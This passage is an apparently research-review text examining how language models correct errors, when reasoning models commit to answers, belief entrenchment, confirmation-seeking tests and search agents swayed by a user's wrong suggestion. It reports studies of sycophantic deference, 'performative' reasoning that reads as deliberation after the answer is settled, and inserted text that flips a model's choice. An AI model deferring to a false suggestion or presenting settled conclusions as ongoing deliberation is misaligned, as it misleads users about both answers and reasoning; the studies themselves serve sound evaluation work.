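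Finding an error and fixing it are separate abilities too. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors but corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A DeepSeek model, the most accurate of the three, had the lowest correction rate, at 16.7%. A model that gets 94% of problems right has few errors left, and those are probably on the hardest problems, so the low rate need not mean that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves.

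### The spectral theory

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat a text as a chain in which each token's vector equals the previous token's vector plus an update. If the matrix Jₜ describes how a small change at one token affects the next, the effect over the whole chain is the product:

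F = J_T × … × J₂ × J₁

The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It determines whether a change grows or shrinks when F acts on it repeatedly. The paper's central claim is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. The paper also claims that a marker such as "Wait" triggers correction if κ, the relative size of the marker's effect on the vector, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

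The theory doesn't match how a transformer works, because the residual stream does not pass from each token to the next.

It also does not account for the difference between a model's error and a user's. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a user's error enters as a fixed token, while the model's own error enters as a disturbance that spreads through the chain. But in Tsui's benchmark, the experimenter inserted both errors as text. Even an error the model generated itself reaches the next step as a token.

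Petrova and Vejsiu's formula for markers fails when ρ is 1 or more, the only range in which their theory predicts a blind spot. They estimate ρ = 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which gives a threshold of −0.13, so even a marker with no effect should work. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in this range. They test "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where they say there is nothing to correct. Their proof also derives a condition with κ below the threshold, whereas the theorem requires κ to be above it.

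Their experimental figures don't support the theory. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, the same as Tsui's average across fourteen, but their own rates for the four (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 36%. Their result for "Wait", 6.9%, is exactly what remains after reducing 64.5% by 89.3%. These figures can't count as independent confirmation, and Tsui's account based on training data has much better support.

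### Moving the error, and recording beliefs first

The models that Tsui tested for the blind spot date from May 2025 or earlier. The test is difficult to extend to newer commercial models because the experimenter has to write the beginning of the model's reply, which most of these models don't allow. The gap may be small in current reasoning models, since training to reason nearly removed it in 2025, but that prediction needs direct testing.

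*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models corrected their own claims more often when the claims were presented as someone else's than when the models were told to distrust themselves or the claims were repeated within their reasoning. Standard instruction-tuned models gained the most, and models that already found their errors gained little. Each setting had only 30 cases, and the method requires something else to locate the faulty claim first. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) similarly has a model review finished work in a separate session, but it does not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

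*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the opposite problem of giving in too easily. Its agent records its claims and its confidence in each before reading the user's reply, so that the reply can't change how strong the earlier evidence seems. But the record also keeps the agent's first judgement in view, and Gemma became overconfident in that condition.

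## When a reasoning model settles on its conclusion

DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most of the errors that Tsui inserted into the model's own turn, so a model can correct an early mistake during a long reasoning trace. But it may settle on an answer before the trace ends. If an agent writes two thousand tokens before it acts, and its answer stops changing after the first few hundred, the evidence it considers later has no effect on what it does. To look for the point where the answer stops changing, researchers can cut a trace short and make the model answer immediately.

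### The influence of the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, made this cut after the first step of a mathematical solution. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because models often use that word when they change approach. They sampled 64 traces per problem from two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 60 problems from AIME, an American school competition.

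For the 7-billion-parameter model, the analysis used only the 38 problems that the model solved in some traces but not in others. When the model's answer after only the first step was wrong, the full trace was 40 percentage points less likely to end in the right answer. The difference was 43 points on the hardest problems and 33 on the easiest.

This comparison doesn't show that the first step steers the rest. A first step can run to thousands of tokens and contain a whole solution. If it does, a right answer at that point means the model has already solved the problem. Problems within each group also vary in difficulty, and harder problems lower accuracy both after the first step and at the end.

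Liao and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they took a correct final write-up, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. With this change, accuracy dropped from 94.8% to 28.5% in the smaller model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in the larger one. The wrong number must have caused the drop, since the two versions were otherwise identical. However, the altered text was an almost finished solution rather than a rough first idea, and the researchers did not insert the same error later in a trace. The result shows that these models often fail to correct a wrong number in their own reasoning, but it does not show that an early error has more influence than a later one.

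They then built a benchmark, LaBoR, from 53 hard problems, each with an incorrect first step written by the 7-billion-parameter model. Seven of the eight models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the bad first step than with the question alone. The eighth, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was the most accurate at 47.2% and lost nothing. One problem is worth 1.9 points, so the losses amount to two to six problems. These losses are much smaller than the 40 points in the first comparison, even though the researchers had kept only first steps from which two smaller models failed to recover. Part of the 40 points is therefore probably due to the difficulty of the problems, although models with low initial scores also have less accuracy to lose.

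They propose discarding bad openings. The model writes 64 openings of 512 tokens each, a reward model (a model trained to rate reasoning) scores them, and only the best 16 continue to an answer. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64, with average changes between −0.1 and +1.1 points in four models, and used less than 30% of the tokens. Most of that reduction comes from finishing 16 traces instead of 64, and would occur with any 16. The method also doesn't help a model recover from a bad opening. An agent could similarly draft several first hypotheses and pursue the best, but the shop agent's bug report contains little that would help a reward model distinguish a stale cache from a failed price job.

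### Forcing a choice throughout the trace

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted traces much more often in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through a 9 × 9 text grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Its input before each move showed the current grid and whether the model held the key, but none of its earlier moves or reasoning. The study therefore shows how a conclusion forms within one trace, but not how it carries over from one move to the next.

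At up to 80 points in each trace, usually 20 tokens apart, the researchers appended a request for an answer and recorded the probabilities of the four possible moves. If âₖ is the most probable move at point k, the commitment point is:

k* = the smallest k for which âⱼ = âₖ at every later point j

Suppose the model's preferred moves at ten successive points are left, left, up, left, up, up, up, up, up, up. The commitment point is the fifth, after three switches. The model also preferred "up" at the third point, so we can tell a commitment from a passing preference only by looking at later points.

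Across 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through the trace, after switching its preferred move an average of 6.0 times. The mean probability of its eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The chance that the preferred move would change by the next point fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed again in 8.9% of cases. The model committed relatively later in longer traces, at a median of 60% in the longest quarter of traces and 32% in the shortest.

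In 753 of the decisions, the researchers also found a sentence in which the model explicitly committed to a choice. The forced choice had settled before that sentence in all but one case, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

That lead depends on a strict definition of textual commitment, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model decides long before it shows any sign of a decision. The sentence that counts as the commitment had to state a conclusion and name the final move, and no later sentence could mention a different move. If a model settles on "up" and then briefly reconsiders "left", its commitment is counted only from a sentence after the mention of "left". The preference settled before the model first mentioned any move as a candidate in only 37% of all decisions. A forced choice also measures what the model would answer if stopped, which it may not have already decided.

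The model seldom switched its preferred move because it had corrected a fact. In 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues asked the model at each sentence whether it had the key, whether the door was open and which neighbouring cells were walls. Of 682 switches in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of those reports was correct. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct. In three decisions that they examined closely, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. In such cases it had the evidence and did not act on it, although a direct question may bring out information that the model did not use when it chose its move.

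### Moving reasoning from one decision to another

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning affects the choice by combining the prompt from one decision (A) with the beginning of the reasoning trace from another (B), in which the model had chosen a different move. They made 396 such pairs, cutting B's trace at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length, and then forced the model to choose.

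The model mostly followed the transplanted reasoning. At all three cuts, B's move had an average probability of 60% to 67%, and A's move 13% to 17%. At the latest cut, the model preferred B's move in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and reasoning came from the same decision. Explicitly telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning switched its choice to the intended move in only 1.0% of cases.

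The model gave more weight to its apparent earlier reasoning than to the correct grid, which was still in the prompt. But transplanting B's trace brings in false facts about where the agent is as well as a hypothesis, because 68% of the sentences before the commitment point read or describe the grid. Similarly, if we pasted notes from another shop's fault into our agent's trace and the agent went on to blame the wrong component, it might be reasoning correctly from the wrong logs.

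The result at the earliest cut is also puzzling. At that point, B's move had a probability of at least 60% even under the wrong prompt. In ordinary runs with the right prompt, the probability of the eventual move averaged only 35% over the first tenth of the trace. The transplanted traces may therefore come from unusually clear decisions, which would make this experiment a poor guide to how strongly a typical opening affects the model.

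A second experiment changed much less text. At each of 240 points, the researchers added one sentence that began with "Wait" and claimed that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, the model's preference always switched to the move in the added sentence. When that probability was 0.95 or more, the preference still switched in 62.5% of cases. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference only 9.6% of the time.

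So the model can be nearly certain and still change its answer if the text changes. A commitment point is where the model's answer stops changing if nobody alters the text. A tool result that contradicts the chosen move could have a similar effect to the added sentence, but it would rarely state the right conclusion outright. The researchers forced the choice immediately after the added sentence, so the model may have just repeated the last move named. They did not test whether it would have returned to its original choice after more reasoning.

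Editing the model's internal states had much less effect. A trained readout of the residual stream at the last twelve tokens predicted how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing the whole state at those tokens redirected 20.8% of choices. Armstrong removed most of the influence of a one-word answer by ablating a single direction, but after long reasoning the model may still be able to recover its conclusion from many earlier positions that such an edit doesn't change.

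### When early settling is reasonable

A model may settle on the right answer halfway through its trace and use the rest to check it, so settling at that point is not necessarily too soon.

By definition, the preferred answer never changes after the commitment point, which can make useful checks look useless. Suppose a model always reaches an answer halfway through its trace, spends the second half checking it, and finds an error in one case out of twenty. In nineteen traces, the preferred answer stays the same after the halfway mark, so the check comes after the commitment point and appears to have no effect. In the twentieth, the check changes the answer, so the commitment point comes after the error is found. The checks in the other nineteen traces could also have changed the answer if they had found an error.

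*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also finds that almost all of gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics problems begin without a confident guess, and that steps before the boundary contribute to the answer. It concludes that steps after the boundary seem to have no causal influence on the answer. However, the single-sentence experiment shows that different text at a late point can still change the choice, so this conclusion should be treated with caution.

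gpt-oss-20b's reasoning text in the grid world gives some support to the idea of checking. After the model committed, the share of sentences that read or describe the grid fell from 68% to 29%, while the share devoted to solving rose from 25% to 45%. Words associated with checking became 3.7 times as frequent. The evidence is weak, though, because the automatic labels for checking sentences were right only 32% of the time.

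Whether it is reasonable for a model to settle early also depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from an unfinished trace: forcing the model to answer, training probes (small classifiers) on its internal states, and having another model read the text.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, forced answers and probes often predicted the final answer from the start, well before the reader could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the trace went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's rate of improvement differed from the reader's by 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

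Ending the trace once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the exam questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. This supports the objection for easy questions, where the model often had its answer early and little of the later text improved it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because it reads as deliberation when the answer can already be predicted. They also found that passages where a model backtracks or suddenly realises something occur almost only in traces where the probe's prediction shifts substantially. These passages are therefore not purely performative, though they did not reliably coincide with the shifts.

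Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether reasoning is worse in traces where the model settles early. They cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, made the model answer at each point, and measured how often those answers matched its final one. They classed a trace as prematurely confident if agreement did not rise clearly along it (a rank correlation below 0.4). A separate model then counted the logical flaws in each trace.

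| Questions | Flaws per trace, prematurely confident | Flaws per trace, gradually confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large only on the common-sense questions, where it also held among correct answers. At a slightly stricter threshold, 12.5% of the prematurely confident traces with correct answers had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others, so being right early does not guarantee sound reasoning.

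The most frequent flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, as one would expect if the model had chosen its answer first. But in the example that Gai and colleagues give, the answer is consistent with the reasoning. The task was to choose an idea that a man called James might *not* like, and the model reasoned that he would probably favour option D, then answered A. The checking model may therefore have miscounted this kind of flaw, at least in questions with a negative.

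Their training experiment gives better evidence that settling early can do harm. They added a term to the reinforcement learning reward that favours traces in which confidence in the correct answer builds gradually and penalises high confidence at the start. On hard versions of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose by 42 percentage points, from about 19% to 61%. The share of flawed reasoning fell by 48 points.

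Gai and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning produced more premature confidence on harder puzzles. They suggest that the model rarely solves hard puzzles gradually to begin with, so training has few gradual solutions to reward. Boppana and colleagues found that models reached answers earlier on easier questions. The two results may not conflict, because Gai and colleagues trained models on puzzles of different difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues tested already trained models on different sets of questions.

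### First guesses that prolong reasoning

An early guess can also delay a conclusion. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a guess that the model never writes in its normal trace. To measure it, the researchers made the model answer immediately, without reasoning, 64 times per question, and compared those answers with the one it reached after reasoning.

The models' first guesses, made without reasoning, were often poor. DeepSeek-R1 answered 3.3% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly this way and 76.7% with reasoning. Across three models and three sets of questions, reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the first guesses differed most from the final answer. On a set of logic questions, for example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 4,214 tokens for that half and 2,966 for the other.

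Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. Dang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much text the model wrote in the trace before reaching its first answer. The amount was about the same whether or not the guess was close, which suggests that the extra text in longer traces came mainly from the model reconsidering that answer.

Two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model support a causal link. The first removed the question from the prompt as soon as the trace contained an answer, and the text after that point became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on two letter-counting tasks and rose on the harder sets, for example from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of one problem out of thirty. But the model also needs the question to check its answer, so removing it might shorten the trace even if the first guess played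 no part.

The second intervention changed the guess itself. For each letter-counting question, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 differently worded statements of a right or wrong answer, then let it reason normally. They trained control models on statements about other questions. Compared with the controls, planting a wrong answer where the model's guess had been good lengthened the trace by 28% and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. Planting a right answer where the guess had been bad shortened the trace by 31% and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

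The researchers suggest that attention to the question brings the guess back into the model's reasoning. When the model wrote words such as "wait", its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level, and probes could recover the direct answer from the internal states at the question. Attention weights alone do not show that this information affected the decision to keep reasoning. Four methods shortened the reasoning traces, but none removed the link between a conflicting guess and additional reasoning.

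In these experiments, the model usually reasons its way past a poor first guess, which mainly wastes time. Self-consistency pressure acts on what a model has already written, and here the model had not written its guess. The shop agent might likewise suspect the cache from the bug report alone, work out that the price job failed, and then recheck the cache several times before accepting that conclusion.

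### Updates that the starting belief predicts

Many questions, such as forecasts or matters of opinion, have no answer key to show whether a model settled too soon. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) propose a test that works without one. It relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, a reasoner's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after seeing the next piece of evidence.

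Take the shop agent, which starts at 75% for a stale cache. It knows that a cached copy is forty seconds old and is about to see whether it shows the old price. With the likelihoods used earlier, the probability that it will is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275, and that result would lower its belief to 27.3%. The new price has a probability of 0.725 and would raise its belief to 93.1%. The average is:

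0.275 × 27.3% + 0.725 × 93.1% = 75%

The agent can expect its belief to move, but it cannot expect a net move in either direction. This is called the martingale property. If Δb is the change in a belief that starts at b, then:

E[Δb | b = p] = 0, for every starting belief p

He and colleagues look for violations by fitting a straight line through a model's updates on many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

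The Martingale Score, M, is the fitted slope β₁. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern called belief entrenchment. Here is an invented example with four questions.

| Starting belief | Update, first model | Update, second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −5 points | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +5 points | 0 |
| Martingale Score | 0.15 | 0 |

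The average starting belief is 50% and the average update is zero, so for the first model:

M = [(−0.3)(−0.05) + (−0.1)(0) + (0.1)(0) + (0.3)(0.05)] / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.03/0.20 = 0.15

The second model never updates its belief in response to evidence, yet it gets a perfect score. The measure therefore detects beliefs that drift further in the direction they already lean, but not a failure to update. A shop agent that stayed at 75% after every tool result would also get a perfect score.

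He et al. tested six models on forecasts from two prediction sites, on disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each reasoning step from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores per step when the models reasoned without a special system prompt.

| Model | Forecasts | Disputed opinions | Paper decisions |
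| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these except GPT-4o's forecasting score differ significantly from zero. Small values can also compound. If M is 0.1 and beliefs drift away from 50%, a belief of 80% would reach about 98% after five steps.

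Ordinary step-by-step reasoning produced positive scores in 51 of 54 cases, including those with two other system prompts. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly helped. The average score across all set-ups was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 without a prompt and 0.082 with a prompt that told the model to favour its initial view. Having the model debate a copy of itself may work better for forecasts, where 12 of 18 scores were negative and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. But for opinions and paper decisions, 35 of 36 debate scores were still positive.

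Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings cannot explain the positive scores. If it rated a starting belief too high by chance, the next update would look like a fall, which lowers M. But a change in wording could explain them. If a model begins cautiously and ends with a firm verdict, its rating becomes more extreme even if it would have given the same forced-choice answer throughout. The scores could also be positive because a model starts out underconfident and rightly becomes more confident as it works through the evidence.

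To show that the drift does harm, He and colleagues compared the scores with forecasting accuracy. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those near 0.04 did worse. This counts against the harmless explanations, at least for forecasts, but it does not prove that entrenchment caused the errors, because it compares whole set-ups. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish the same link for paper decisions. They also did not let the models search for new evidence, as an agent would.

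### The hypothesis lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a theory of why longer reasoning might make a model overconfident. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model draws a hypothesis, h₀, at the start of its trace.
- Each later token depends on h₀ and tends to agree with it.
- The final answer is right only if h₀ was right.
- Stated confidence rises with the share of the trace that agrees with h₀.

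If a model is nearly 100% confident in its first hypotheses when they are right, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by roughly the fraction that are wrong times its confidence in those wrong ones. If 30% are wrong, a rise in that confidence from 60% to 90% would widen the gap from 18 to 27 percentage points.

Most of the theory's conclusion follows directly from its assumptions, because overconfidence has to grow if reasoning can raise confidence but cannot change the answer. The rise in confidence does not follow from the other assumptions. If each token has a 90% chance of agreeing with h₀, the expected share of tokens that agree is 90% whether there are ten tokens or a thousand. The assumption that the first hypothesis determines the answer also conflicts with the grid-world traces, in which the preferred move switched six times on average. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that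 the theory is an idealisation and that real models can revise their hypotheses.

Their evidence comes from testing Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, using four prompts that ranged from asking for no reasoning to asking for a thorough solution with checks. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only without reasoning. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and uncertain answers may have been more likely to be excluded.

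The results mostly go against the theory. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most thorough reasoning. The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to 25, which implies that average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. However, accuracy dipped from 73.2% with brief reasoning to 65.3% with a moderate amount, and one wrong answer to a logic question recurred with full confidence under two of the prompts. Neither is strong evidence of lock-in, because there were so few questions.

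The paper's main claim is about a different measure, expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Hiremath and Hiremath report that this error was highest with brief reasoning, at 0.104, compared with 0.044 without reasoning and 0.015 with the most thorough reasoning. But the error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in some groups offsets underconfidence in others when the gap is calculated, but not when the error is. The gaps were 0.49 without reasoning and 0.25 with the most thorough, so the errors reported for those two conditions are impossible under the paper's own formula, and the figures can't support a claim about how calibration changes with reasoning.

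Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a rule for stopping a trace early. At intervals, the model would sample several answers and stop once its stated confidence was more than 0.1 above the share of samples that agree. They have not tested the rule, and they note that it fails when all the samples give the same wrong answer.

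## Search agents that start from a wrong hypothesis

The models in the reasoning-trace experiments mostly had their evidence from the start. A search agent has to decide what to look for, so a wrong hypothesis can misdirect its search before it has read anything. Rule-discovery games isolate that decision because the agent designs every test and each result is a yes or no.

### Tests that fit the guess

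Jhaveri and colleagues built such a game from Wason's 2-4-6 task. The model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule. In each of 45 turns, it guesses the rule and proposes a new triple, then learns only whether that triple obeys the rule. Every starting triple satisfies four rules, and each of the four is the hidden rule in a separate game, so the model can't tell from the starting numbers which one is right. Each model played 80 games.

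In one example, the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even, and the starting triple was 12, −36, −36. The model guessed that the second and third numbers had to be equal. It tested 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, got a yes both times, and kept its guess. Both triples fit the guess and the true rule, so neither test could show that the guess was wrong. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have shown this, because that triple fits the true rule but not the guess. In an example with a different prompt, the model did test 2, 4, 6, and its next guess was correct.

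Wason's ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across the models, so for 12% to 42% of a model's tests, a "yes" would have contradicted its hypothesis. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Contradicting tests per fitting test | Rules found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.35 | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.15 | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 0.72 | 23% |
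| Qwen3-14B | On | 0.19 | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.50 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.14 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 0.66 | 73% |

Among models in the same mode, those with a higher ratio tended to find more rules. But turning reasoning on lowered the ratio in all three Qwen3 models and still raised their success, so the choice of tests can't be all that matters. The scoring also gives credit if any guess in a game was right, even one the model later dropped, so a model that changes its guess often has more chances to succeed.

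Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts psychologists had developed for people. With Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick one feature of the example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. With Dual-Goal, it has to find two rules, one for triples that follow the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other triples, called MED. A triple that contradicts the model's DAX guess is therefore also a fitting test of its MED guess.

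| Prompt | Rules found, reasoning on | Rules found, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 42% | 19% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, is the average for the reasoning models alone. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal made the models worse. Some of the gain might come from longer reasoning, since Dual-Goal nearly doubled the tokens Qwen3-8B wrote per turn. But longer reasoning can't explain all of it, because QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% with Think-in-Opposites while writing less.

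A further check makes it less certain that contradicting tests caused the gains. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of the possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites then raised the ratio from 0.87 to 1.91 in Qwen3-14B and from 1.00 to 2.05 in Qwen3-32B, but the share of rules found stayed at 79% for Qwen3-14B and rose only from 77% to 79% for Qwen3-32B. They attribute the small effect on rules found to the easier task. The result also fits with the prompt helping mainly by making the model think of other rules, since the list had already supplied them.

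Fine-tuning can replace the Think-in-Opposites prompt. After fine-tuning on its own tests under that prompt, Qwen3-32B found 64% of the rules with the ordinary prompt, up from 41%. It also improved from 57% to 77% on a different game, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The 8-billion-parameter version did not improve significantly on that game. However, it got better at retrying competition mathematics after the experimenters told it that its answer was wrong, reaching 60% instead of 33% on one set of problems, though an agent in ordinary use would seldom get that feedback.

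### When a fitting test can refute a guess

Wason's later critics objected that a test that fits the guess can still refute it. Suppose the hidden rule is that all three numbers end in 1, and the model guesses that all three are odd. The triple 3, 5, 7 fits the guess but gets a no, so the guess is wrong. If the rule is instead that all three are odd, and the model guesses that all three end in 1, every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule and gets a yes. Only a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 3, 5, 7, can show that the guess is too narrow.

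Jhaveri and colleagues say their hidden rules are generally broad, though the test set includes narrow ones such as "all end with 1". *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) objects that the study neither guarantees that first guesses will be too narrow nor tracks how each guess relates to the rule. Its game uses words instead of numbers. A player might see three vertebrates (a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier) when the hidden category is "animal". Players usually start with a category that is too narrow, and they can discover this only from an example outside it, such as an insect.

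Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of games, and 27% of its tests fitted its current guess. The models without extended reasoning found the category in at most 41% of games, and 66% to 82% of their tests fitted their current guess. In a regression over all 1,200 games, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of fitting tests was associated with about one-third lower odds of success. Almost all the models had too narrow a guess on more than half of their turns, so a high share of fitting tests is a fair sign of a poor strategy in this game.

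The result is still a correlation, and it comes from a game that Bertolazzi and colleagues designed to reward testing cases outside the current guess. It also does not explain some failures. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point proposed a rule about spelling, such as every word starting with the same letter. A stricter test of that kind of hypothesis would help the model less than a different idea would.

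### A user names the wrong author

Errors are harder to trace in search than in a number game, because the agent sees only what its queries return. To trace them, Xiao and Yu invented 1,000 small worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of about 18 words. All the names are fictional, so a model can't know the answer from training. The agent has a keyword search that returns up to three titles with snippets, and a second tool that opens one document in full.

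In one world, the user asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, and the right answer is Dagny Vantiel. In the condition that matters most here, the user adds that they believe the author was Maren Corvane but are not sure, and asks the agent to check. Three documents support each name. The Vantiel documents are first-hand records from the time and the Corvane documents are later attributions, so an agent that reads both sets has grounds to choose between them. The agent can make up to eight tool calls.

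Xiao and Yu ran ten models on the same 200 questions with and without the wrong suggestion. They excluded one, Fable 5, because it often returned empty responses, and more often in one condition than the other. In the table, counter-evidence means a document that supports the right author. Each pair of percentages shows the rate without the suggestion, then with it. The last column shows what share of the runs that opened counter-evidence gave the wrong name.

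| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened it | Wrong name after opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
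| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost most of its accuracy because it no longer found the counter-evidence. A rough calculation supports this. Assume that Luna answers correctly in 81% of the runs where it opens counter-evidence, as it did without the suggestion, and in none of the other runs. With the suggestion, it opened counter-evidence in 55 percentage points fewer runs, so its accuracy should fall by 55 × 0.81, or about 45 points. The measured drop was 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives 42 points, which matches the measured drop.

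This happened because the suggestion changed what Luna searched for, raising the share of queries that contained the wrong candidate's name from 14% to 79%. A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" favours documents that mention that name, and the documents for Vantiel use different words. The query is a fitting test of the same kind as 4, 6, 6, because it can turn up support for Corvane but is unlikely to turn up the rival. Xiao and Yu point out that the search tool is part of the problem, since a model that merely repeats the user's words gets the same one-sided results as a model that prefers evidence for the user's view. A search engine that matched meaning instead of words might return less one-sided results.

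Qwen3-Next's searches returned a document for the right author in 66% of runs, only 9.5 percentage points less than without the user's suggestion, but it opened one in just 25.5% of runs. It may have dismissed the document based on the title and snippet it saw, or it may have stopped once it had read something that agreed with the user.

MiniMax M2.5 opened the counter-evidence in most runs but still gave the wrong name in 45% of them, compared with 23% without any suggestion. Across all runs, this error rose from about 17% to 30%, which accounts for about 13 of the 21.5 points lost. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 show the same pattern, though they made this error much less often without a suggestion.

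The two Sonnet models and Opus 5 had no detectable loss. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the data rule out an effect of more than five points in either direction. Opus 5 put the suggested name into 29% of its queries, up from 16%, but it still found the other side.

### Trust in the user as a rival explanation

These losses follow a hypothesis that a user suggested, so they may reflect deference, and they are weak evidence about hypotheses that an agent forms itself. Correct suggestions raised accuracy in all nine models, by between 2 points and Luna's 30.5. If those figures held in practice, suggestions would help Luna on average as long as users were right more than about 59% of the time. At that rate, its 30.5-point gain from correct suggestions would offset its 43.5-point loss from wrong ones.

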